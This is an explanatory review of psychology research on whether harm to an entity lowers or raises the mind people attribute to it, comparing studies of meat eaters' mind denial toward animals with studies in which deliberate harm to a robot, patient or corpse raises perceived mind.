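# Whether harming an entity raises or lowers the mind people attribute to it

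## How people judge minds, and where the two findings collide

Mind attribution, also called mind perception, is the judgment that something has mental capacities, for example that a dog can feel pain or that a company can make plans. Psychologists usually measure it with ratings, which they have collected for people, animals, corpses, God and machines. Harming an entity can change its ratings, but researchers disagree about whether harm raises or lowers them.

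Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, showed meat eaters a picture of a cow standing in grass and asked them to rate its capacity to think and feel. The ratings were lower when people had read that the cow would go to slaughter than when they had read that it would go on grazing. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, asked people to read a story about a robot named George and rate its capacity for pain. The ratings were higher when the man in the story stabbed the robot with a scalpel than when he oiled its circuits.

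Bastian and colleagues explain the cow's loss of perceived mind by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own conduct, which people are motivated to reduce. Most meat eaters dislike the thought of hurting animals but eat them anyway. They could give up meat or stop caring about animals, but it is easier to decide that a cow doesn't have much of a mind to suffer with. Mind denial means lowering one's rating of an entity's mental capacities, whatever the motive. It overlaps with dehumanization, a wider term for seeing a person as lacking human qualities, including a mind. "Dehumanization" is an odd word to use for a cow or a robot, since nobody thought either was human. But Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, follow earlier psychologists in extending it to nonhumans, on the ground that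 people can deny an animal or a machine traits such as emotion and warmth, and that it can fare worse as a result.

The rise in mind attributed to the robot has a different explanation. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) argue that witnessing a wrong leads people to perceive a mind in the victim. They reported the same rise for a corpse and for a patient in a vegetative state. The rise appears with entities that observers are unsure have minds, which Küster and Swiderska (2020) call liminal minds in *Seeing the mind of robots*.

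Each explanation is plausible by itself, but the two conflict. If seeing harm makes people perceive a victim who can suffer, they should have attributed more mind to the cow on its way to slaughter, and if people deny mind to whatever gets hurt, they should have attributed less to the robot. The two cases also differ in other ways. The meat eater benefits from the cow's death, while the reader of the robot story gains nothing from the stabbing and did not do it. Most people also think a cow has some sort of mind before they hear about its slaughter, but they do not think this of a robot. Either difference might explain the conflict, or neither might.

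### Experience and agency

The ratings in both lines of research go back to an online survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. It included 13 characters, among them a fetus, a baby, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a family dog, God and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Respondents saw the characters two at a time and marked on a five-point scale which had more of a given capacity, such as feeling pain. Each survey covered one capacity and all 78 possible pairs. There were 18 capacities, plus six questions about the respondents' own attitudes to the characters, and respondents completed 2,399 surveys.

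The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying scores that account for many correlated ratings, and found two, experience and agency. Experience concerns feeling and covers eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. Agency concerns doing and covers seven, including self-control, moral sense, memory and planning. A character can score high on one and low on the other; for example, respondents credited God with a great deal of agency and very little experience.

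It is still an open question how cleanly experience and agency separate. Some capacities go with both almost equally. In *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), consciousness has a weight of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Later researchers have counted one, two or three dimensions. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) argues for one, based on four studies in which every participant rated at least 40 entities on every capacity. The distinction is still worth keeping here because the robot experiments depend on pain in particular, and because experience and agency relate to morality in different ways.

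That second point comes from the attitude questions in the 2007 survey. Respondents said which of two characters it would pain them more to hurt if they had to hurt one. Their reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its experience score and only 0.26 with its agency score (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). When respondents chose which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the correlations were 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Gray and colleagues connect this to an old philosophical distinction between moral agents, who do right or wrong, and moral patients, who have it done to them. Adult humans are usually both. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, give a puppy as an example of a pure moral patient, since we protect it from harm and do not blame it for injustice, and a corporation as roughly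 the reverse.

Feeling matters so much for protection because if an entity can feel pain, people have a reason not to harm it that doesn't depend on its owner. A car can't feel pain, so denting it is wrong only because of the owner. The ability to plan doesn't directly supply a reason like this, since a planner that felt nothing wouldn't suffer if its plans were spoiled. A drop in perceived experience therefore has moral consequences that a similar drop in perceived agency may lack, and a meat eater with an uneasy conscience has more to gain from doubting that cows feel pain than from doubting that they plan.

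The pattern also holds for newer machines. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) covers ratings of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Perceived experience predicted standing as a moral patient, and perceived agency predicted standing as a moral agent. Participants rated the AI systems very low on experience.

### How a typical experiment works

A survey of this kind compares different entities. To learn how harm affects the mind people attribute to an entity, researchers need to keep the entity the same and vary only what happens to it. Most do this with a vignette, a story of a paragraph or two, sometimes with a picture.

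The robot experiments by Wieringa and colleagues are a good example. All participants read a story about George, a complex social robot. The researchers randomly assigned whether each participant's story had the man in charge of George harm it or maintain it, and whether it gave George the ability to detect and show emotions. To check that the harm had registered, they asked participants how right or wrong the man's behavior was. Participants also rated their agreement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with the statement that George could feel pain and with 18 other statements, such as that George could feel fear or make plans. Each participant's mind attribution score was the average of those 18 other ratings, excluding the one for pain. The final samples had 429 people in the first experiment and 677 in the second.

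People differ greatly in how readily they see minds in machines, but randomly assigning a few hundred participants spreads those differences about evenly across the groups. Any sizable difference between the group averages must then come from the stories, though not necessarily from the harm if the stories also differ in other ways. In the first of these experiments, the harmed robot had a scalpel in its "sensors" while the other robot had oil on its "circuits", and sensors may suggest feeling a little more than circuits do. This is a small worry, but it shows how a few words could affect the result.

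Bastian and colleagues had 66 participants each rate a cow and a sheep, one described as grazing and the other as destined for meat. Participants rated both animals on 15 mental capacities, from 1 ("definitely does not possess") to 7 ("definitely does possess"). The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the food animal 4.08.

A gap of 0.22 on a 7-point scale is what you would get if every participant rated the food animal one point lower on about three of the 15 capacities and the same on the rest. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's ratings differ, was a little over 0.8 for both animals. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of those for the grazing animal lie within one standard deviation of the average, roughly between 3.5 and 5.1. The effect of the slaughter sentence is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two sets of ratings overlap almost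 entirely. If you draw one rating at random from each set, the grazing animal's will be higher about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The standardized difference, Cohen's *d*, can have two quite different values for the same data when each person gives both ratings, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. One method divides the average gap between the two animals by the spread of the ratings, as above, which gives about 0.26. The other divides it by the spread of the differences between each person's two ratings. People who rate one animal generously tend to rate the other generously too, so these differences vary less than the ratings do, and the result is larger. Using the second method, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) report 0.40 for the same finding in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used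 for Food*, which would mean that about 65 people in 100 rated the food animal lower. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one compares fairly with the robot experiments, where each person read a single version of the story and so has no second rating to subtract.

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens warns against relying on these labels, since even an effect of 0.1 would be worth having in a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates. For this dispute, the direction of an effect matters more than its size, but harm did not move the average rating across the midpoint of the scale in either experiment. The food animal's rating was still just above the midpoint after it fell, while the stabbed robot's was well below the midpoint even after it rose. Most readers still disagreed that the robot could feel pain, though less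 firmly.

### What the dispute is about

Three questions about harm and minds are easy to confuse: whether perceiving a mind in something restrains people from harming it, whether harm to something changes how much mind people perceive in it, and whether it actually has a mind. The cow and robot findings conflict only on the second.

There is a fair amount of evidence on restraint, and most of it suggests that people are more reluctant to harm things that seem to have minds. Ladak and colleagues showed 1,163 people descriptions of artificial entities that varied at random on 11 features, and asked how wrong it would be to harm each one. All 11 features affected these judgments, and the capacities for emotional expression and moral judgment mattered most. The study measured what people call wrong, which may differ from what they do. Wieringa and colleagues cite an experiment closer to actual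 behavior, in which people hesitated more to strike a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading about its personal preferences and experiences. These findings are compatible with both the cow and the robot results, because a person can be reluctant to hurt things with minds and still change how much mind they attribute to something after it is hurt.

A correlation alone is consistent with influence in either direction. In their 2012 article, Gray and colleagues discuss a study of prison staff in which executioners dehumanized inmates more than guards and support staff did. Taking part in killings may have led the executioners to dehumanize inmates as a way of living with the work, or people who already dehumanized inmates may have been readier to take the job. The staff were not randomly assigned to their posts, so the comparison cannot settle which happened. The correlation of 0.85 between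 perceived experience and reluctance to harm is ambiguous in the same way. Ward, Olsen and Wegner made a claim about direction when they wrote that "minds do not create morality but that morality creates minds". Establishing that requires an experiment in which the researcher decides who reads about harm, not a survey of existing attitudes.

The ratings are poor evidence of whether cows or robots really have minds. The cow in the picture is the same whichever sentence appears above it, so if one sentence lowers its score, the change is in the rater. Gray and colleagues state explicitly that their theory requires only that people perceive a suffering victim, whether or not there is one, and that people's perceptions of a mind can contradict the biological evidence. Likewise, a rise in a robot's ratings doesn't show that it feels the scalpel, and the low scores most people give machines don't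 prove that it feels nothing.

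## The case that people deny mind to what they harm

Many people care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. It is more a puzzle than a contradiction, because the question is how so many people do both comfortably. Meat eating is a good place to look for mind denial because it is a harm that most people help pay for and do not intend to stop.

Suppose a woman who is fond of animals is about to eat a beef stew and feels uncomfortable when she is reminded that someone killed a cow for it. If she decides that cows feel and understand very little, she can conclude that the killing did the cow little harm and doesn't conflict with her fondness for animals, so her discomfort goes away. She doesn't have to do this deliberately, and the belief is easy to change because hardly anyone knows for certain what a cow can feel.

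Rothgerber (2014), in *Efforts to overcome vegetarian induced dissonance among meat eaters*, distinguishes three ways to describe meat eaters' discomfort. Eating meat may clash with their dislike of hurting animals, with their knowledge that it harms animals, or with their view of themselves as compassionate. Attributing less mind to the animal would ease all three, but so would other responses Rothgerber lists, such as avoiding the subject, not connecting the meat with the animal, and finding justifications for eating it. So the theory predicts only that meat eaters will tend to deny mind when the clash is hard to ignore.

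Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, proposed in 1957, centered on inconsistency itself. The action-based model, a later version by Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, adds that inconsistency bothers people because conflicting thoughts get in the way of acting. When someone has committed to doing something, a thought against it slows her down, and the discomfort pushes her to change that thought. The stew eater has committed to her dinner, so she changes her view of the cow and eats the stew.

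Bastian and colleagues adopt this model, which makes their explanation easier to test. If they are right, people should deny mind to animals most strongly when they are about to eat meat, and people who don't eat meat should not do so at all. Denying mind to animals should also make meat eaters feel better.

### Three studies of meat eaters

The first study was a survey of 71 psychology students at an Australian university. The researchers left out eight vegetarians. The students rated 32 animals, from gorillas and dogs to snails and houseflies, on ten mental capacities, and said whether they would eat each one. The more mind students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it, but the correlation across the 32 animals was −0.42, so perceived mind accounted for only about 18% of the variation in edibility. Perceived mind correlated more strongly with how bad students would feel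 about eating the animal (0.77) and how wrong they thought it would be (0.80).

This fits mind denial, but the same pattern would appear if people preferred to eat animals that they already thought had little mind. Jacobs and colleagues repeated the survey with 959 American meat eaters and found almost the same correlation across animals (−0.45). When they compared people instead, participants who were willing to eat more of the animals gave only very slightly lower ratings of mind (−0.06). If each person's own appetite drove the denial, those participants should have given clearly lower ratings. The survey seems instead to reflect a shared view of which animals are food, and it doesn't show whether that view or the low opinion of the animals' minds came first. Even the correlation across animals depends on which animals are included. Jacobs and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Possidónio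 and colleagues that used mostly mammals and birds and found no such link.

The slaughter experiment described earlier, in which meat eaters attributed slightly less mind to the animal bound for slaughter than to the grazing one, avoids the problem of whether the harm or the lower rating came first. Bastian and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 57 vegetarian students, who rated the two animals almost identically, at 5.06 for the grazing animal and 5.07 for the one bound for slaughter. The dissonance explanation predicts this, because vegetarians may find it upsetting to read about slaughter but have no meat eating of their own to justify.

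However, the vegetarians were about four years older on average than the meat eaters, and they filled in the questionnaire near a vegetarian restaurant on campus, while the meat eaters did so in a laboratory. Bastian and colleagues say these differences make a direct comparison difficult.

The groups differed more in how they rated the grazing animal, which vegetarians scored about three quarters of a point higher than meat eaters did. That gap is more than three times the drop after the slaughter sentence. Bastian and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of small discomforts may gradually change how meat eaters see food animals, until they feel no clash unless something brings it up. On that view, most of the denial happens before the experiment begins. But the gap would also arise if people who see a lot of mind in cows were more likely to give up meat.

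Two other comparisons between meat eaters and vegetarians also cannot show that eating meat lowers the mind people attribute to animals, because the participants chose their own diets. Hankins (2024) found that vegetarians and vegans credit most kinds of animals with more mind than omnivores do. *A comparison study of meat eaters and non-meat eaters on mind attribution* (2019) found that meat eaters rated the minds of animals that people eat below those of pets, while people who ate no meat made hardly any distinction. The second result is more informative, because a general fondness for animals should raise the ratings of pigs and dogs alike.

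### Roast beef, apples and dried nuts

The third study by Bastian and colleagues presented participants with real meat. First, 128 students each rated a cow or a sheep and then spent about 20 minutes on an unrelated task. The researchers then invited them to join a study of consumer behavior in which they might have to eat meat. Anyone who preferred not to could instead cross out the letter *e* in a passage of text, a task the researchers had made dull so that people would want to stay in the study. Eight students declined, which left 120 who had freely agreed to eat meat if asked.

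All 120 then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. The researchers told one group that they would taste the meat, a roast with rosemary and garlic, and the other group that they would taste apples. The food was on the table while they wrote. After the essays, the experimenter left to fetch plates and asked the participants to fill in one more rating while they waited, this time of the animal whose meat they had written about.

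The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those about to eat meat, and from 4.40 to 4.38 among those about to eat apples. The meat group's rating therefore fell by 0.26 points more, or about a third of a standard deviation. If expecting meat made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred.

This is the strongest evidence for the dissonance explanation. Everyone had agreed to eat meat and had just written about where it comes from, but only the people about to eat it lowered their ratings. This result also counts against two rival explanations: that thinking of an animal as raw material is enough to make it seem mindless, and that people see less mind in anything that comes to harm, whether or not they have a stake in the harm. If either were true, the apple group's ratings should have fallen too.

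The apple group also poses a difficulty. Its members were willing to eat meat and had just thought about how animals become meat, which is roughly the situation in which the slaughter sentence lowered ratings, yet their ratings didn't fall. Bastian and colleagues suggest two reasons: participants could leave the killing and butchering out of their essays, and because they would be eating apples, they had no immediate need to justify eating meat. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

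After the second rating, participants filled in a mood scale, because if this explanation is right, denying mind should bring relief. The meat group reported slightly more negative emotion than the apple group (2.03 against 1.84), but a difference that small could easily be chance. Across both groups, participants who had lowered their ratings more tended to report less negative emotion, with a correlation of −0.19.

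Bastian and colleagues then asked how much of the effect of expecting meat on negative emotion ran through the change in mind ratings. This part is called the indirect effect, and the remainder is the direct effect. Expecting meat lowered mind ratings by an extra 0.26 points, and each point of lowering went with 0.45 points less negative emotion. The indirect effect is therefore about 0.26 × 0.45, or 0.12 points of relief. Since the meat group still felt 0.19 points worse overall, the direct effect must be about 0.31 points of extra negative emotion. Denying mind therefore offset a little over a third of the bad feeling caused by expecting to eat meat.

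This argument holds only if denial caused the better mood. The researchers randomly assigned people to meat or apples, but they could not randomly assign whether people denied minds. A participant whose essay made her realize how much cows suffer might attribute more mind to them and also feel worse. That would produce the same correlation even if denial made no one feel better.

*The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then judged the moral status and mental states of a cow. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef lowered their ratings of the mental states needed for suffering only indirectly. An indirect effect can exist even when the two groups' average ratings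 don't clearly differ, so the experiment is better evidence that eating meat reduces moral concern than that it reduces perceived mind. People might first decide that the cow doesn't matter much and then adjust their view of its mind to match.

### Whether the order of the questions explains the drop

In the slaughter experiment, every participant rated the grazing animal first and the food animal last, so the two ratings differed in order as well as in the animal's fate. People may get bored and give lower numbers the second time they rate the same 15 capacities, in which case the second rating would have been lower whatever happened to the animal. Bastian and colleagues varied whether the cow or the sheep came first, which controls for differences between the two species but not for any effect of repeating the ratings.

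The one published direct replication has the same weakness. Jacobs and colleagues kept the grazing animal first, and their 959 participants gave it an average rating of 4.81, against 4.66 for the food animal. With so many participants there is very little doubt that the second rating was lower, but the replication can't show whether the slaughter or the order lowered it. Jacobs and colleagues found no order effects, but they tested only whether it mattered which species or which of their two studies came first. In a review published alongside the editor's recommendation of the replication, *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"* (Chambers, 2024), Florian Lange made the general point that any limitation of the original study also limits what its repetition can show.

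The vegetarians and the apple group provide better evidence against boredom as the explanation, because boredom should have lowered their second ratings too. The vegetarians filled in the same questionnaire and showed no drop. The apple group also rated an animal twice, and their ratings barely changed.

Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) ran the most direct test, in *Meating of the Minds*. They asked American omnivores to pick a meat dish to cook in the coming week, then showed them a cow or a pig standing in a field and the same kind of animal going through slaughter. About half saw the slaughter first. The 311 participants in the final sample gave the animal in the field an average mind rating of 4.84 and the animal going to slaughter 4.64, and the order made no difference.

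However, Tan and colleagues changed the picture as well as the order. Their slaughter condition showed the slaughter itself, while Bastian and colleagues had shown an animal standing in grass both times. In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the order the same for everyone. Participants first rated cows or pigs after seeing a picture of one in a field. One group then saw the slaughter picture, and the other saw the field picture again with a text about the coming slaughter. Ratings fell after the slaughter picture but hardly at all after the text.

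| Experiment | Participants | Rating without slaughter | Rating with slaughter | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, text, meat eaters | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.26 |
| Bastian and colleagues, text, vegetarians | 57 | 5.06 | 5.07 | none |
| Jacobs and colleagues, text | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, picture, order varied | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.15 |
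| Tan and colleagues, picture, slaughter last | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.16 |
| Tan and colleagues, text, slaughter last | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

The result for text alone is further evidence against the order explanation, since this group also rated the slaughtered animals last and its ratings barely changed. But this condition was also the most like the original experiment, and it did not reproduce the original result. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reminder may have to be vivid to cause enough conflict. That is hard to reconcile with the much larger replication, in which plain text was enough, and the difference between their own picture and text groups was small enough that it could be due to chance. The wording of the question is another possible explanation. In this experiment, Tan and colleagues asked about "cows" or "pigs" in general, not about the particular animal in the picture,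 and people may find it easier to think less of one cow bound for slaughter than of all cows.

Apart from that condition, the newer experiments consistently show a real but very small drop of about 0.15 standard deviations, a little over half the original figure. In a random draw of one rating from each set, the unharmed animal's would be higher about 54 times in 100, compared with 57 for the original figure.

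Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to repeat the slaughter experiment and test whether the drop is larger in people who eat meat, but they do not seem to have published a result. Tan and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Kunst and Hohle that found no mind denial. Nobody seems to have combined the experiments in a meta-analysis, which would better estimate the size of the drop and might show whether studies that found nothing have gone unpublished.

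### Which meat eaters deny most

If dissonance causes the denial, the people who feel the most conflict should deny the most. Tan and colleagues set out to test this. They reasoned that the conflict requires both a wish to eat meat and a wish not to harm animals, and that some people find conflict harder to bear than others. They therefore expected stronger denial among people who are attached to meat, people who care about animals, and people who cope badly with conflict.

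Their results give some support to the first prediction. In the second experiment, ratings fell clearly among people strongly committed to eating meat but not at all among the least committed. The first experiment found no such difference. In both experiments, people more committed to eating meat saw less mind in the animals overall, which would fit the idea that denial builds up over a lifetime.

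The prediction about caring for animals failed. People who scored high on compassion did not lower their ratings more than others in either experiment, and in the first experiment neither did people who felt close to animals or had more empathy with them. This is a problem for the theory, because someone who doesn't care about cows has no conflict to resolve. Tan and colleagues suggest that caring people may put up with the conflict or resolve it another way, such as by giving up meat. That could be right, since the participants were all omnivores and the people who care most about animals may already have given up meat and so not been in the sample.

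The evidence about coping with conflict is mixed. In the first experiment, denial was stronger in people whose moods swing easily and in people who scored low on openness/intellect, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a willingness to accept uncertainty. Tan and colleagues predicted that emotional volatility and the intellect side of this trait would matter again in the second experiment, but neither did. The openness side mattered instead, as did people's ability to manage their emotions. Tolerance of ambiguity, measured directly, made no difference in either experiment.

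The positive results from Tan and colleagues are less impressive because they ran so many tests. They checked 34 personality measures for a link with denial in the first experiment and 32 in the second. Even if personality had nothing to do with denial, about one test in 20 would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, or one or two in each experiment. They found seven significant links in the first and three in the second, and no measure was significant in both. They did not correct for the number of tests in this part of the work, and they describe the first experiment's results as preliminary for that reason.

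### How well dissonance explains the drop

Nobody can observe dissonance directly, so the explanation's credibility depends largely on other experiments on the theory. The most popular kind is called induced compliance. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favor of them. According to the theory, if she feels that she chose to write it, she can't use the experimenter's instructions as an excuse, so she should ease her discomfort by becoming more favorable to higher fees.

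Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested whether people change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse to argue against their own view. The study had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own view after a reminder that it was entirely up to them, others wrote the same essay on instruction, and a third group wrote about something neutral. The reminder made people feel freer but did not change their attitudes. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant full support for the unpopular policy, the average was 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. Both groups were more favorable than the neutral group, which averaged 2.14 and differed from the reminder group by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

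The 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that they had used as their model reported a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people in each group. Such small groups were normal. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind and found an average of 17 people per group, whereas detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes 86. The experiment with the roast meat had about 60 per group, far more than the average for dissonance research but still fewer than 86.

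Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, objected to the replication because even the participants who were told to write felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues replied that participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and that researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory. They also say their results do not disprove the theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment.

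None of this affects the finding that meat eaters rate animals slightly lower when they read about slaughter or see it, since the ratings fell in Jacobs and colleagues' replication whatever the reason. It also only partly weakens the roast meat experiment. Bastian and colleagues gave everyone a free choice because choice matters in dissonance theory, but they compared people who were about to act against their concern for animals with people who were not, rather than people with and without a choice. Their comparison is closer to the one between an essay against one's own view and a neutral essay, where Vaidis and colleagues did find a difference.

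The replication casts more doubt on the idea that discomfort drives the change. Vaidis and colleagues found that people who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than people who wrote the neutral essay, as the theory predicts. But among those who were given a free choice and argued against their own view, the ones who felt worst ended up least favorable to the policy. If people change their minds to escape discomfort, more discomfort should lead to more change.

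Bastian and colleagues found the same pattern among their meat eaters, where the people who felt worst had denied the least mind, and took it as a sign that denial brings relief. Relief could also explain the essay results, but it fits them less well because Vaidis and colleagues asked people how they had felt while writing, before they had reported any change of attitude, although people may misremember this. People with firm convictions may simply feel bad about going against them and not change them. If that is also true of meat eaters, the correlation between denial and better mood is not evidence of relief. Tan and colleagues found this correlation again in their second experiment but not clearly in their first, and the same two explanations are possible there.

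The theory is also hard to test because it allows so many ways of reducing dissonance. A meat eater who lowers her rating of the cow's mind confirms it, but one who doesn't is no evidence against it, since she may have turned her attention elsewhere, found a justification or learned to live with the conflict. Sleegers and colleagues warn that such flexibility can make dissonance theory impossible to refute. To avoid that, the theory would have to predict which people will deny minds and which will do something else. Tan and colleagues tried to make such predictions, with little success.

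These problems would not rule out a weaker explanation, that people see less mind in an animal because it suits them to. Bastian and colleagues acknowledge that their results also fit moral disengagement, the tendency to switch off one's moral standards to excuse a harm, as people may do when their own group has killed others. They prefer dissonance because meat eating is a normal, continuing habit and not a misdeed that needs excusing afterwards. Both accounts include the weaker explanation, but they differ over whether an unpleasant feeling of conflict has to come first. The best evidence for the weaker explanation is the contrast between the students waiting for roast meat and those waiting for apples. Jacobs and colleagues left that experiment out of their replication, and nobody else seems to have published a direct repeat of it.

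## The case that seeing harm makes people perceive a mind

People who only witness a harm have no conduct to justify, and they sometimes sympathize with the victim even when it is a machine. In 2015 someone beheaded hitchBOT, a robot that was hitchhiking across the United States as a social experiment, and many people expressed sympathy for it on social media. But their sympathy doesn't show that the beheading changed how they saw the robot. Küster and Swiderska point out that the story could hardly have attracted so much attention if people didn't already have a reason to care about hitchBOT.

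### How a wrong could lead people to perceive a mind

The explanation comes from the theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologist Kurt Gray developed with several colleagues. According to the theory, people understand a wrong as something that a moral agent does to a moral patient, and these two form the dyad, or pair. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. Murder fits this pattern. People don't see much wrong in a hailstorm flattening a crop, because the hailstorm has no intentions, or in a man kicking a stone, because the stone can't suffer.

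People can use the pattern in two ways. In dyadic comparison, they judge an act more harshly the more closely it matches the pattern. In dyadic completion, they first judge an act wrong, then fill in whatever part of the pattern is missing. The harm-made mind is a case of dyadic completion in which the missing part is a victim who can suffer.

Suppose a man reads that a nurse is secretly starving a patient in a permanent vegetative state. He sees that the nurse is acting on purpose and that it is wrong. Because he thinks of a wrong as something one person does to another, he expects a victim, and the only candidate is the patient. He would normally say that the patient is unaware of everything. But victims of starvation suffer, so once he thinks of her as the victim, he starts to think that she may feel some pain. It is then easier for him to believe that she is also conscious or afraid.

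He may do all this quickly and without noticing. Ward, Olsen and Wegner call the result an "intuitive cognitive error". It is an error because the wrongness of the act is no evidence that the patient can feel what is done to her. The nurse is betraying her patient and trying to kill her, which would be wrong even if the patient felt nothing.

Schein and Gray call the combination of comparison and completion the "dyadic loop", and use it to explain why moral disagreements become polarized. Someone who already thinks abortion is wrong may perceive more mind in a fetus, which makes abortion seem worse and leads her to perceive still more mind. The loop never starts for someone who sees nothing wrong with abortion. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* suggests that the harm-made mind could help explain fierce disagreements over abortion, assisted suicide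 and animal rights.

Dyadic completion predicts that ratings of mind will rise in response to wrongdoing, not damage alone. The rise should begin with the capacity for pain, and it should occur among onlookers who have no part in the harm. Helping should have a similar effect, because people who do good are also moral agents under the theory, and a kindness needs a recipient.

### A patient, a robot and a corpse

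Ward, Olsen and Wegner ran four experiments with three kinds of victim that most people would say have no working mind. The first was about Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state. As Live Science describes the story, participants read that Ann did not respond to stimuli, depended entirely on hospital staff, could not feel pain and was not expected to recover. One group read that her nurse took proper care of her. The other read that the nurse unplugged her food supply every night, hoping she would starve, because a relative named in Ann's will had promised the nurse money. Both groups then rated Ann's awareness, agency and ability to feel pain. The group that read about the nurse unplugging the food supply attributed more mind to her overall.

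This result is striking because participants had just read that Ann could not feel pain, yet they still leaned at least slightly toward thinking she could. The robot's case is different because readers have to guess what it can feel, and the harm might help them guess.

The robot was George, whose story Wieringa and colleagues later borrowed. In the story, George could make several thousand different movements and had "surprising emotional capabilities", including detecting and showing happiness, surprise and fear. Its caretaker, Dr. Richardson, stabbed it because he envied the man who had created it. Participants who read about the stabbing thought George more conscious than those who read about the oiling did. The third kind of victim was a corpse that a mortician violated. Swiderska and Küster report in *Robots as Malevolent Agents* that participants attributed more mental capacities to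 the corpse than a comparison group that read about no harm did. In a fifth experiment, harm lowered the ratings when the victim was a fully conscious woman.

According to Wieringa and colleagues, the smallest effect that Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported was 0.38 standard deviations. That is larger than the drop in any of the slaughter experiments. But later experiments with robots and robot-like faces found much smaller effects, so 0.38 is probably too high.

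The researchers also tested whether people attribute pain to a victim before they attribute other mental capacities. Harm made participants rate the victim as more capable of pain, and the higher pain ratings accounted for higher ratings of agency and experience. Dyadic completion predicts this, but so do other explanations. Someone who thinks a robot can feel pain will usually think it can feel fear too, so the two ratings would rise together whichever came first. Participants might start with a vague sense that the victim has a mind and then conclude that it can feel pain.

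People might also begin by feeling sorry for the victim. Küster and Swiderska showed people computer-generated faces with or without a burn, and asked how much pain each face could feel and how much empathy they had for it. The burn raised ratings of mind by about 0.54 points through these two responses, 0.30 through pain and 0.25 through empathy (figures are rounded). If feeling sorry for something leads people to attribute a mind to it, they would do so without a wrongdoer, and seeing a robot crushed by a falling tree would have the same effect as seeing one stabbed by its keeper.

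### Whether wrongdoing or damage causes the rise

Comparing deliberate harm with accidental harm helps to decide between these explanations. Ward, Olsen and Wegner found that accidental harm did not have the same effect on perceived mind as deliberate harm. If the ratings rose only because people associate the scalpel in George's sensors with pain, an accident with the same scalpel should raise them just as much. The finding fits dyadic completion well, because an accident may cause damage but has no wrongdoer for whom the reader must find a victim.

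Wieringa and colleagues addressed this point by rewriting the story for their second experiment. In the original, Dr. Richardson might have meant to hurt the creator he envied, which would make the creator the victim and George a damaged possession. In the new version, Richardson had built George himself and harmed it because he was bored with the work of keeping it running, and he knew he was harming it.

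Other research suggests that people see more harm in deliberate acts, even when the victim is human. Küster and Swiderska cite experiments in which people found electric shocks more painful when they believed the shocks were deliberate. If intention changes how much pain people feel, it is not surprising that it also changes how much pain they see in others.

Küster and Swiderska's own experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that wrongdoing causes the rise in perceived mind. Each of their 253 participants saw one picture of a hand holding a taser or a flower toward a human or robotic face. Half of the faces had a burn. The burn raised ratings of mind, but what the hand held made no clear difference.

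| Picture of the robotic face | Average mind rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Taser, burn | 2.28 |
| Taser, no burn | 2.00 |
| Flower, burn | 2.42 |
| Flower, no burn | 2.26 |

These ratings are only weak evidence that damage matters rather than wrongdoing, because the taser didn't test wrongdoing well. The hand threatened the face but hadn't yet done anything to it. Participants also didn't think it very wrong to point a taser at a robot. They rated it 3.63 on a scale from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"), and they rated the flower 4.35. In Wieringa and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the stabbing 2.33 and the oiling 5.14 on a similar scale, a difference about four times as large.

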